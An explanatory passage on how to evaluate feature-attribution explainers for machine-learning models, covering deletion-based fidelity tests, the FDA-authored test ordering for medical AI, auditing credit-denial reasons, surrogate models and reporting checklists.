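**Comparing explainers during development.** A developer usually wants an explainer that will reveal faults in a model. A good approach is to test explainers first on a model with known workings, then on the developer's own model by deleting random sets of several features from its inputs. Single deletions alone would favour occlusion by construction and could miss redundant features. Correlation is usually fairer than mean squared error here, since explainers often report importance in different units.

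Some apparent disagreements between explainers come from their settings. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explainers explain the same output and use the same features. The developer should then compare the explainers' baselines and treatment of missing features, and measure each explainer's sampling error against a run with a larger budget. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement.

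*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes an order for testing explanations in medical AI. The first test is whether explanations stay similar when the input changes slightly, followed by tests of plausibility, fidelity and usefulness to doctors. Testing usefulness last saves money because studies with doctors are expensive. Single Deletion is one of the fidelity tests the paper suggests.

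Testing plausibility before fidelity is a mistake when the aim is to find faults. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises sick patients from patient information in the background of the image. An accurate explanation would highlight that information and score badly on plausibility, so the developer might discard it before testing its fidelity. The order made no difference in their comparison on synthetic mammograms, where Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM on both measures.

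An auditor reviewing one decision needs to know whether the stated reasons account for that applicant's result. If the features form five or six groups, there are only 32 or 64 combinations for each reference profile, so the auditor can test them all. The results are more informative than any summary score because they show which groups matter alone, which matter together and which are redundant.

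The size of the scores may not matter in such an audit. A denial notice lists reasons without amounts, so B and C would produce the same notice. Missing a principal reason is much worse than getting a score's size wrong, so single-deletion correlation is a poor choice when features are redundant. If the explanation gives amounts, infidelity over all combinations is a better test.

When a surrogate will replace the model, its predictions themselves matter, so the tester should measure MSE or R-squared on new, realistic inputs. Correlation is unsuitable because it can miss large errors, such as C predicting 60 for an input where the model's output is 9. The tester should also compare the surrogate with a constant prediction and report errors separately for important groups of people.

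Using the right features matters less for this purpose, as long as the data stay the same. A surrogate that uses x5 in place of x1 works well until the two are no longer correlated. If the surrogate will make real decisions, someone also has to test it against real outcomes, as Eshbaugh's insurance example showed.

### What to report

Lago and colleagues propose an "explainability card" to accompany a medical product. The first part describes the method and software, the intended users and task, the known limitations, and how the developers validated the explanations. The second gives the test results. The framework sets no pass marks, so these have to be defined and justified for each application.

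Sarpong and Commey have a more technical checklist of ten items for attributions, which they offer as a proposal and not an agreed standard. It asks authors to state:

- the model and the exact output they are explaining
- what counts as a feature, and any scaling or smoothing of the scores
- the baseline
- how the method represents a missing feature
- the path or sampling scheme
- which mathematical properties the method guarantees
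- the number of samples, the random seeds and the estimated error
- the result of a sanity check, such as whether the explanation changes when the model's weights are randomised
- at least one measure of fidelity and one of stability
- the known weaknesses that apply

Their illustrative entry for a credit-risk model reports exact Shapley values for 14 features, using a baseline of 1,000 reference records. It also includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which can distort the scores.

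The entry gives an infidelity of 0.012 under small random noise, which is hard to judge on its own. The output is a probability, so 0.012 corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points. If the noise usually changes the probability by less than that, an explanation that scores every feature zero would have a lower infidelity.

The checklist also lets authors pick their own measure of fidelity, so they can choose the most flattering one. Shanklin and colleagues want them to report the measure's full specification and explain why it suits the purpose. Someone promoting explanation B could satisfy the checklist's fidelity item by reporting a single-deletion correlation of 1.00. A fuller report would add that the correlation falls as more features are deleted at once, and that B's MSE is slightly worse than that of a constant prediction.
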